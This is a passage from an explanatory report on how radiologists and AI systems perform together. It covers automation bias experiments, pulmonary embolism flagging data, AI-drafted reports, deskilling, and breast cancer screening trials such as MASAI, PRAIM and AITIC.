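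This condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI missed only 5 of the 100 cancers, again independently, the radiologist would find 4 of those 5, and the AI would find 19 of the 20 she missed. Even if she kept all 4 of her finds, she could dismiss at most 3 of the 19 useful flags and still find more cancers than the AI. Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap" in their analysis of seven clinical cases. When the AI is much more accurate, people may correct it less, which removes the benefit of having them there.

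If the radiologist and the AI tend to miss the same cancers, more cancers go undetected by both. Suppose 20 of the 100 cancers are faint. The radiologist misses 14 of these and 6 of the 80 clearer ones, while the AI misses 11 faint and 4 clearer ones, so their totals are still 20 and 15. If the misses are independent within each group, both miss about 7.7 of the faint cancers (20 × 0.70 × 0.55) and 0.3 of the clearer ones. That is about 8 in all, compared with 3 if the misses were independent across all 100. In the worst case, the radiologist also misses every cancer the AI misses. Both then miss 15, and even a radiologist who used the AI perfectly could find no more than the 85 that the AI finds alone.

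There is some evidence that AI and radiologists miss some of the same lung cancers. Researchers at University Hospitals Cleveland looked at chest X-rays taken more than three years before patients were diagnosed with lung cancer. The original radiologists had reported no nodule on any of them. An AI program called qXR-LN flagged 26.7 percent of them (Imaging Technology News, 2026). A second reader that catches a quarter of such cases would be useful, but the program did not flag the rest. Some of those tumors may not have been visible yet, or may not have existed, so we can't tell how many both the radiologists and the program missed.

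The example also leaves out healthy patients. A radiologist who adds nothing to the AI's sensitivity may still be needed to clear its false alarms, such as the 696 in the screening example at the start. Curtis Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether every detection is real.

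### Aneurysms that only one reader found

The Northwell aneurysm study comes close to measuring how much a radiologist and an AI could add to each other. The radiologists read all the scans in routine practice without seeing the AI's results, so neither influenced the other. Aidoc's AI had a sensitivity of 84.6 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for the radiologists. The two agreed on more than 96 percent of scans.

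The published percentages fit the following numbers of aneurysm cases.

| | AI found it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 110 | 30 |
| Radiologist missed it | 55 | not counted |

The 55 cases that only the AI found would raise the radiologists' total from 140 to 195, the 39 percent increase the study reports. But the reported sensitivities are correct only if there were 195 aneurysm cases in total, the number that the radiologists or the AI found. The total therefore excludes aneurysms that both missed.

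The number of cases that both the radiologists and the AI missed can be estimated the way biologists estimate a fish population from two catches. The AI found 110 cases that the radiologists had found and 55 that they had missed, a ratio of two to one. If the AI's misses are independent of the radiologists', the same ratio should hold among the cases the AI missed, so the 30 that only radiologists found imply about 15 that nobody found. The true sensitivities would then be about 67 percent for the radiologists and 79 percent for the AI. If small aneurysms are hard for both to detect, as seems likely, more than 15 cases went unseen and both sensitivities are lower.

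The 39 percent increase also depends on radiologists accepting all 55 of the AI's extra finds. About 78 percent of the AI's flags were correct, compared with 93 percent of the radiologists' positive reports, which works out to about 46 false alarms for the AI and 11 for the radiologists. The radiologists would therefore have had to pick out the 55 aneurysms they had missed from among up to 101 new flags. If they had dismissed half of those aneurysms, they and the AI together would have found about 167 cases, barely more than the 165 the AI found alone, though presumably with fewer false alarms.

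### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can test how radiologists respond to wrong advice by deliberately giving it to them. Automation bias is following the machine's output when one's own reading would have been right, and much of the early work on it in radiology used mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues showed 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and asked which women to call back for more tests. The readers could see the CAD program's marks, but the researchers had chosen the cases so that its output was wrong for half of the cancers.

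Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without CAD and caught more of the cancers on average. The difference was greatest for cancers that the program had not marked correctly. The readers with CAD apparently took a missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer. Real CAD programs failed less often than this one, and the two groups were made up of different people, so the effect in a clinic could have been much larger or smaller.

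Nearly two decades later, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
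|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong, but little difference when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

If doctors do worse when an AI's advice is wrong than when it is right, that does not by itself prove automation bias, because a real AI tends to fail on difficult images. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), 69 doctors, 25 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays on which a real model had been right two-thirds of the time. With the model's answer as their only aid, the doctors were right on 64 percent of the X-rays it got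 right and 27 percent of those it got wrong.

The paper treats this gap as a sign that doctors trust AI too much, but there was also a gap when the doctors worked without AI. They were right on 45 percent of the X-rays the model got right and 24 percent of those it got wrong. Compared with those scores, the model's wrong answers did no measurable harm, and its right answers helped a good deal. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is less open to this objection because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the errors did not depend on which images are hard for a model.

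Language models add a new risk because they give reasons for their answers. In a study published in Radiology in August 2026, a team led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET, a scan that shows how active tissues are. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that the readers had help from two models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, an older model that worked from the images themselves, was right 27 percent.

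The team scored the quality of each rationale on a five-point scale. When the rationale was better, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but also accepted more incorrect ones (odds ratio 1.71). Suppose readers given a weaker rationale would reject 30 percent of correct suggestions and accept 30 percent of incorrect ones. With the better rationale, they would reject 25 percent of the correct suggestions and accept 42 percent of the incorrect ones.

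One patient's lump on the front of the chest wall was a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumor, with a rationale that scored four points out of five. Four of five readers accepted this diagnosis. In another patient, with a fungal infection called mucormycosis, three of five readers first chose the wrong diagnosis, but all five gave the right one after seeing the model's well-argued answer. Distrusting good arguments in general would have led readers to reject correct answers like the second one.

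Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept incorrect suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which agrees with the mammogram experiment. The better results also depended on radiologists describing the images before GPT-5 could reason about them.

### Who benefits from AI

If some radiologists reliably used AI well, a hospital could give it only to them. Yu and colleagues looked for such people among 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment. They measured error as how far a radiologist's probability was from the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all findings, AI increased one radiologist's error by 1.3 points and reduced another's by 1.4. The effects were much larger on the broad question of whether an X-ray was abnormal, ranging from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

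Radiologists with more than six years' experience, specialists in chest imaging and people who had used AI before did not benefit reliably more or less from AI than others. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones either, but they can appear to if researchers use the same AI-free readings to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who has bad luck on those readings will probably get better results next time, whether or not she has help. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same readings for both, they found a strong relationship between skill and improvement. It lost statistical significance when they used separate patients for each measurement.

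The AI's accuracy on the case mattered more than these characteristics. Inaccurate predictions made the radiologists' judgments worse across all findings combined and for half of the individual findings. The radiologists therefore showed automation bias as well as the automation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found in the same experiment. A radiologist can give the AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong.

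In November 2026, Martin reported a clearer pattern in data from all 227 radiologists. He added a second characteristic, calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time is well calibrated if their average confidence is 91 percent, but not if it is 98 percent. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were less accurate without AI gained more from it, by about 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference in accuracy (one standard deviation). Among equally accurate radiologists, those with better calibration gained more, by about 0.5 points.

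This makes sense, because someone who makes more mistakes has more to gain from advice, and someone who knows when they might be wrong can take it when they need it. The differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points. But neither relationship was statistically significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used, and the one for calibration weakened under another standard measure, so a hospital would be unwise to choose who gets AI on this evidence.

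### Five years of AI flags for blood clots

Radiologists in experiments know that no patient depends on their answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead studies radiologists' clinical work at a large academic health system in the United States, which installed AI at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists signed between 2012 and 2024, including 62,915 after the AI arrived.

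All the scans were of a type doctors order when they suspect a clot, which shows up as a dark gap in the dye. The AI marks each scan positive or negative. A positive result moves the scan to the top of the worklist and brings up an orange alert with the key image and a heat map, while a negative result brings up only a grey sign. The radiologist decides and signs the report in either case.

| Per 1,000 scans | AI flagged a clot | AI did not flag a clot |
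|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot | 89 | 16 |
| Radiologist did not | 17 | 878 |

Radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the AI's positive results and 97 percent of its negative ones. Both figures are averages that count each radiologist equally, so the second is slightly lower than the table implies. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the gap could arise without any difference in trust, because most scans are normal and readers easily agree on those. For example, if 10 percent of patients have a clot and two readers each have a sensitivity of 88 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, the second reader, without seeing the first's results, will agree with 97 percent of the negative ones but only 73 percent of the positive ones.

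In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12 percent, and the rate then stayed roughly level. They disagreed with 2 to 3 percent of its negative results throughout.

This could be learning or automation bias. Suppose that of 100 AI flags, 88 are real clots and 12 are false alarms. In the first year, radiologists reject all the false alarms but also 18 of the real clots. By the second year, they have learned that the AI is usually right and reject only the false alarms, so 18 more patients get the treatment they need.

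Suppose instead that 70 of the flags are real and 30 are false. In the first year, radiologists correctly reject all 30. In the second, they look less closely and reject only 12, so 18 patients without a clot receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. In both versions, the hospital's records show rejections falling from 30 to 12, because they contain the AI's result and the radiologist's diagnosis but not whether the patient actually had a clot. To tell the two versions apart, independent experts would have to read a sample of the flagged scans without seeing the AI's result or the radiologist's diagnosis.

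Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that incentives could also have lowered the rejection rate, since a radiologist who overrules a correct flag might later have to defend the decision. The maker also improved the interface during the study, and the sites adopted the AI at different times. Any of these could lower the rate without a change in the radiologists' judgment.

Radiologists still differed in the fifth year. The 5 percent who disagreed with the AI most rejected about half or more of its positive results, while the typical radiologist rejected none. Some of this difference is chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, which would bring about seven positive results a year. Women rejected 11.6 percent of positive results and men 18.0 percent, while experience had no clear effect. The researchers compared many groups, so the difference between men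 and women may not appear in other studies.

They also recorded how often radiologists held the pointer over the AI's preview image. Those who did this for about a quarter of the flags agreed with the AI most, 91 percent of the time. The agreement rate was 81 percent both for those who hardly ever looked at the preview and for those who looked at it most. The radiologists who hardly ever looked may have been ignoring the AI, and those who looked most may have been checking it carefully. If so, a hospital could not tell from the agreement rate alone which radiologists were examining the AI's reasons.

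### Workload and deaths after the rollout

The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, which is still a tiny part of a radiologist's work. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that productivity doubled, because fewer people may have shared the scans or doctors may have ordered more of them. The total number of scans was 16 percent higher after the AI arrived, even though the period before it was longer. Monthly scans grew from about 300 in 2013 to between 1,200 and 1,600 in the period from late 2020 to 2022.

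The average time from a doctor's request to the diagnosis hardly changed, going from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, but this includes the wait for the scanner, so it is a poor measure of reading time. For patients with a clot, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours, even though the AI was supposed to bring their scans forward. One reason may be that the AI acted far more as a second reader than as triage. For the typical radiologist, 99.7 percent of its alerts came after the radiologist had opened the scan.

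Death rates within 30 days, 90 days and a year were about the same before and after the AI arrived. This suggests the AI did no large harm, but the comparison could not reveal a modest benefit or harm. More than 30 percent of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those treated. If the AI had led radiologists to find 5 more clots per 1,000 patients, treatment would have saved about one life per 1,000, lowering 30-day mortality from about 5.0 to 4.9 percent. Chance could easily hide a difference that small between two groups of 42,000 patients. The patients had also changed. Emergency departments accounted for 56 percent of the scans before the AI arrived and 75 percent after.

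Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1 percent of scans before the AI and 10.3 percent after. The AI may have changed few diagnoses, or the extra clots it helped radiologists find may have roughly balanced the false alarms it helped them avoid.

### What follow-up scans add

When the radiologist and the AI disagree, a later scan might show which was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the AI, only 1,375, or 3.8 percent, had another within 30 days. The radiologist and the AI had disagreed about very few of them. The published percentages correspond to about 48 patients in whom only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and 26 in whom only the AI had.

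Among the 48, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 26 on the second scan, and both found one in 7. In the remaining 15, the radiologist again saw a clot that the AI did not. The radiologist had rejected the AI's flag in another 26 patients. Both later found no clot in 17 of them and a clot in 8, and only the radiologist found one in the last patient.

The 26 clots that had apparently vanished may have been real rather than the radiologists' mistakes, because those patients would normally have started blood thinners after the first diagnosis, and a small clot can dissolve within a month. Similarly, the 8 patients with a clot on the second scan could have developed it after the first. Doctors order repeat scans for patients who get worse or whose first result they doubt, so these few patients are unlikely to resemble the others about whom the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

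More direct evidence comes from Northwell Health, where radiologists and Aidoc's software agreed on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism (Iversen 2026, *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*). The researchers also checked who was right in the remaining cases, and the AI was right in 23 percent of them, according to an early count in AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. At that rate, the radiologists would have been right on about 550 of the roughly 700 disputed scans, or about one in 60 of all scans, and the AI on about 160.

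If that count is roughly right, radiologists correct the AI on this task about three times as often as they wrongly overrule it. But they had access to its results while working, so the count leaves out cases where they wrongly followed it.

### Reports drafted by AI

A radiologist who edits an AI's draft has to catch errors in a whole report, not just judge one flag. Aidoc's First Read, for example, analyzes the image and writes preliminary report text for the radiologist to correct. Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA gave the chest X-ray version a Breakthrough Device Designation in June 2026. The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

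In Aidoc's study of more than 20,000 cases, 2.4 percent of CT reports written with First Read had a discrepancy likely to be clinically important, compared with 4.4 percent of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3 and 4.8 percent. The specialists who graded the reports did not know which radiologists had used First Read.

This is the largest improvement in ordinary reports among the studies here, and the blinding is a strength because it kept the specialists from favoring the AI's side. But blinding could not make the two sets of cases equally difficult or the two sets of radiologists equally skilled, which would normally take random assignment. The company that released the results also makes the product and describes the study as preliminary.

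The lower error rate doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed, either. If First Read's uncorrected drafts had errors in 10 percent of cases, the radiologists caught most of them, but if the figure was 2.4 percent, their corrections made no net difference. Measuring their contribution would require grading the drafts before anyone edited them.

Other recent evidence is less favorable. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues in which the same readers read chest X-rays with and without AI. They were faster with it but not more accurate. The two studies tested different products in different settings, so both results may be right.

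### Reading first, and other remedies

Hospitals can reduce automation bias by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The AI's result then can't influence where they first look, and the hospital can count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it. Xiao Wenbo similarly proposes that radiologists read each scan before RADAR checks it.

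Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output does not by itself stop readers from accepting its errors. The readers in Song's study chose a diagnosis before they saw the language model's suggestion, and good rationales still led them to accept wrong answers. Reading first also takes extra time, and it can't work with drafted reports, which are meant to save the radiologist from starting from nothing.

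Another remedy is to display the AI's confidence. In Song's study, readers made better use of the models' advice when the models' confidence was higher, even after the team adjusted for other differences. But a confidence figure helps only if it is accurate, and the chatbots in Radiology's Last Exam often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Radiologists also need to know how to use the figure. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw a probability for every finding, but on average the AI did not help them.

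Solomon and colleagues tested whether example images help doctors check an AI's answer. If the AI diagnosed a collapsed lung, for instance, the screen also showed four X-rays on which doctors had confirmed a collapsed lung. When the AI was right, doctors who saw the examples were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw only the answer, a difference well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, both groups were right 27 percent of the time. Heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray influenced the AI's answer did no better.

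### Loss of skill and the training of new radiologists

Radiologists who rely on AI for years may get worse at reading without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centers. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI.

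The researchers compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Looking for growths while steering a camera also differs from reading a finished scan. But a fall of about a fifth within months is large enough that hospitals should test for a similar drop in radiology. They could have radiologists read some scans without AI and compare the results from year to year.

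Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place, a concern Xiao also raises about junior radiologists who rely on RADAR. The experts in the mammogram and language model experiments resisted wrong advice better than beginners did, and they had learned to read scans by doing it themselves. If a hospital uses AI to make up for inexperience, it may end up with fewer people who can recognize the AI's mistakes.

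AI can also help with training. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) describes a program that tracked which diseases radiology trainees saw each day. When it found a gap, the trainees received teaching cases to fill it. This could be especially useful for rare diseases, which trainees might otherwise not see for years. But trainees will get little practice finding the disease themselves if the AI's answer is already on the screen when they read those cases.

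## What happened when AI entered breast cancer screening?

Breast cancer screening is probably the best test of whether AI can take over reading from radiologists. For each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, a radiologist decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. Screening programs make this decision for very large numbers of women, nearly all of them healthy, and later find out whether most of the decisions were right. If the further tests also look suspicious, a biopsy usually shows whether the woman has cancer. If radiologists clear a woman who has cancer, she may develop symptoms before her next appointment. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening round.

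Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, make up about 30 percent of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after the screening, some don't show on a mammogram, and some are visible but missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. On those figures, a reader who spotted every visible cancer would catch another 6 to 9 percent of all cancers in these women.

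Much of Europe uses double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. European programs can therefore replace one reader with AI and still have a radiologist look at every image.

### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

American radiologists used software on mammograms long before deep learning. According to Mousa, the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and in early trials radiologists did better with it than without it. From 2001, Medicare paid $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with CAD. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms.

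In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice, covering about 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven of the clinics had adopted CAD, and doctors there did 20 percent more biopsies than before but found no more cancers. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues found little or no benefit with digital mammograms either. Mousa also cites a review in which CAD led to 10 percent more callbacks without finding more cancers, while a second radiologist found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for CAD in 2018.

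The early trials may have been misleading because radiologists read differently in a test than in a clinic. In one study of 27 mammogram readers, accuracy on a standard set of images had almost no correlation with accuracy on real patients. In a clinic, radiologists also had to dismiss CAD's false marks. Some were probably reassured when CAD left an image unmarked, as readers were in the 2004 mammogram experiment.

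Today's systems learn their own features from far more images. They also give the whole examination a score, which is of more practical use to a screening program. CAD added marks to mammograms that a radiologist was going to read anyway, so it could hardly save work. A program can use a reliable score to decide how many people need to read each mammogram.

### The Swedish MASAI trial

Testing whether such a score works in practice requires a randomized trial, and radiology has few of them. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found only one randomized trial among their 21 comparisons of AI with human readers, and it was on mammography screening.

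In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The women had their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

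The team published its final results in January 2026. The table combines figures from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with counts from ecancer and detection rates from Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
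| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The radiologists in the AI group also did 44.2 percent fewer readings. They found 29 percent more cancers with about the same rate of false alarms, so AI-supported screening did much better than CAD had.

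The 12 percent drop in interval cancers is less certain. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20 percent, meaning the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.20 times the rate without it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI screening met the non-inferiority standard. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

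The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 versus 48) or of more aggressive types (43 versus 59), but the numbers are small and chance could explain the differences.

### The extra cancers in the AI group

The AI group had 420 cancers, counting those found at screening and in the two years afterward, while the double-reading group had 355. Random assignment should have produced roughly equal numbers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 were probably slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Chance could also account for part of the gap.

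The extra cancers also make the gain in sensitivity look bigger, because a cancer not found at screening counts as a miss only if it causes symptoms within two years. If AI had only moved 11 cancers from the interval group to the screening group, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8 to 76.9 percent (273 of 355), which is less than half the reported gain.

An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the additional cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is some reassurance, but a small invasive cancer can also be slow-growing. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round should help clarify this, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the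 extra ones were early finds.

The trial also tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, all in one country.

### What a 44 percent cut means for 100,000 women

A screening program that reads 100,000 women's mammograms twice does 200,000 readings. A 44.2 percent cut would leave 111,600. Every woman still needs one reading, so 11,600 of these would be second readings, and about 12 percent of the women would have two readers while the rest would have one.

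At MASAI's rates, radiologists using AI would find 640 cancers at screening instead of 500. Interval cancers would fall from 176 to 155 at the observed rate, but the confidence interval extends to about 208.

The time saved is smaller than the percentage suggests. According to the Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a radiologist takes 30 to 60 seconds to read a screening mammogram. At that speed, 88,400 readings take between about 740 and 1,470 hours. If a full-time radiologist works 1,600 hours a year, the program saves less than one full-time position. In practice it might save more, because nobody can read mammograms all day without a break. The study also found that replacing one of the two readers would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they also examine women with symptoms and do other work.

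Additional recalls take up some of the time that AI saves on reading scans. MASAI's published ratios imply that radiologists recalled about 8 percent more women in the AI group, and examining a recalled woman takes far longer than reading a mammogram.

### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. Two radiologists still read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose for every examination whether to use Vara MG, a viewer with AI. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it.

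The AI tagged about 57 percent of examinations as normal. It also provided a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. A radiologist first read these without help, and if she judged one clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 17.6 percent more cancers in the AI group than in the other, 6.7 versus 5.7 per 1,000 women. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

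Most of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. This left more of the suspicious examinations, and therefore more cancers, in the group without AI. To correct for this, the researchers had to change their analysis plan and compare examinations with the same kind of AI tag and the same pair of readers. Their checks suggest that the correction worked, and the bias would have made AI look worse. Vara staff co-wrote the paper, however, and the result is weaker evidence than MASAI's, though the two agree.

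PRAIM reports in more detail what the AI and the radiologists each contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say the program would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156, and it will take two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

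### AI as the second reader

A simpler arrangement replaces one of the two radiologists with AI. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women, according to Eisemann and colleagues. AuntMinnie reports that AI alone was also on par with two radiologists, though it was alone only for the first reading. A panel of radiologists discussed the suspicious examinations before any recall.

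AI saves less work when more cases go to arbitration, a further reading to settle the decision. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that people at two centers did 46 percent fewer readings when AI was the second reader, after allowing for mammograms the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 142 percent at one center and 22 percent at the other, largely because the second center already sent every suspicious case to arbitration, while the first sent only disagreements. AI still saved time overall, even assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of different ways to use AI, Roy, Sossavi and Molière prefer sorting by risk because they conclude that it consistently halves the workload, while an AI second reader may just move work to arbitration.

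Google tested its mammography system on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the system caught 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both percentages are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. In a simulation, using the AI as second reader cut reading time by 32 percent and increased detection by 17.7 percent.

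The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients. They found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold. If they had relied on results from past examinations alone, the AI would have been deployed with the wrong threshold.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

If one radiologist still reads every mammogram, AI can replace only the second reader, which saves at most half of all readings. This would save nothing in the United States, where there is usually only one reader. To save more, a program has to let AI clear some mammograms alone.

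In PRAIM, radiologists found few cancers in the mammograms that AI considered normal. The AI group had 154,891 of these mammograms. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, about 1.2 percent of all the cancers in the group. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every 7 across the whole group. Reading a mammogram tagged as normal took 39 seconds on average, so two readers together spent about 170 hours for each cancer found.

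Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. Human readings would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls by 15 percent, and detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI. Leaving those mammograms unread would have missed 20 cancers, far fewer than the number found through the safety net.

The true loss could be larger than 20 cancers, since the count excludes those that the AI and both radiologists missed. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at mammograms tagged "normal". The group that read without the AI viewer found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, almost twice the rate in the group that used the viewer. The numbers are small, and the groups differed in other ways, but this difference is what one would expect if the tag made radiologists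 less attentive.

Other researchers have estimated the losses from past or parallel readings:

- In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a model of sorting with at least one human reader cut the workload by 44 percent and missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious version cut it by 37 percent and missed none.
- Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would read only those the AI rated as high risk. Human readings would fall by about 70 percent, and the program would miss 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. Giving the AI a woman's earlier images did not significantly improve its accuracy.

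If a program that screens 100,000 women normally finds 500 cancers, a 2.7 percent loss means missing cancer in 13 or 14 women. A program might accept this if AI helped radiologists find more cancers in the remaining mammograms, but the women whose cancers were missed would not benefit.

The strongest test so far of leaving mammograms unread is the AITIC trial, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that it included 31,301 women. Each examination went through both standard double reading and an AI strategy, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Under the AI strategy, nobody read the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*.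 ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the AI used in the trial.

The strategy cut human readings by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it led to 14.8 percent more recalls and failed the trial's non-inferiority test on that measure (cancer.fr, 2026). Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles.

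| Study | Who reads a low-risk mammogram | Human readings | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist | −44% | +29% | +8% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist and AI | −50% | +4% | −4% |
| PRAIM, calculated | AI alone | −57% | +17% | −15% |
| AITIC | AI alone | −64% | +15% | +15% |

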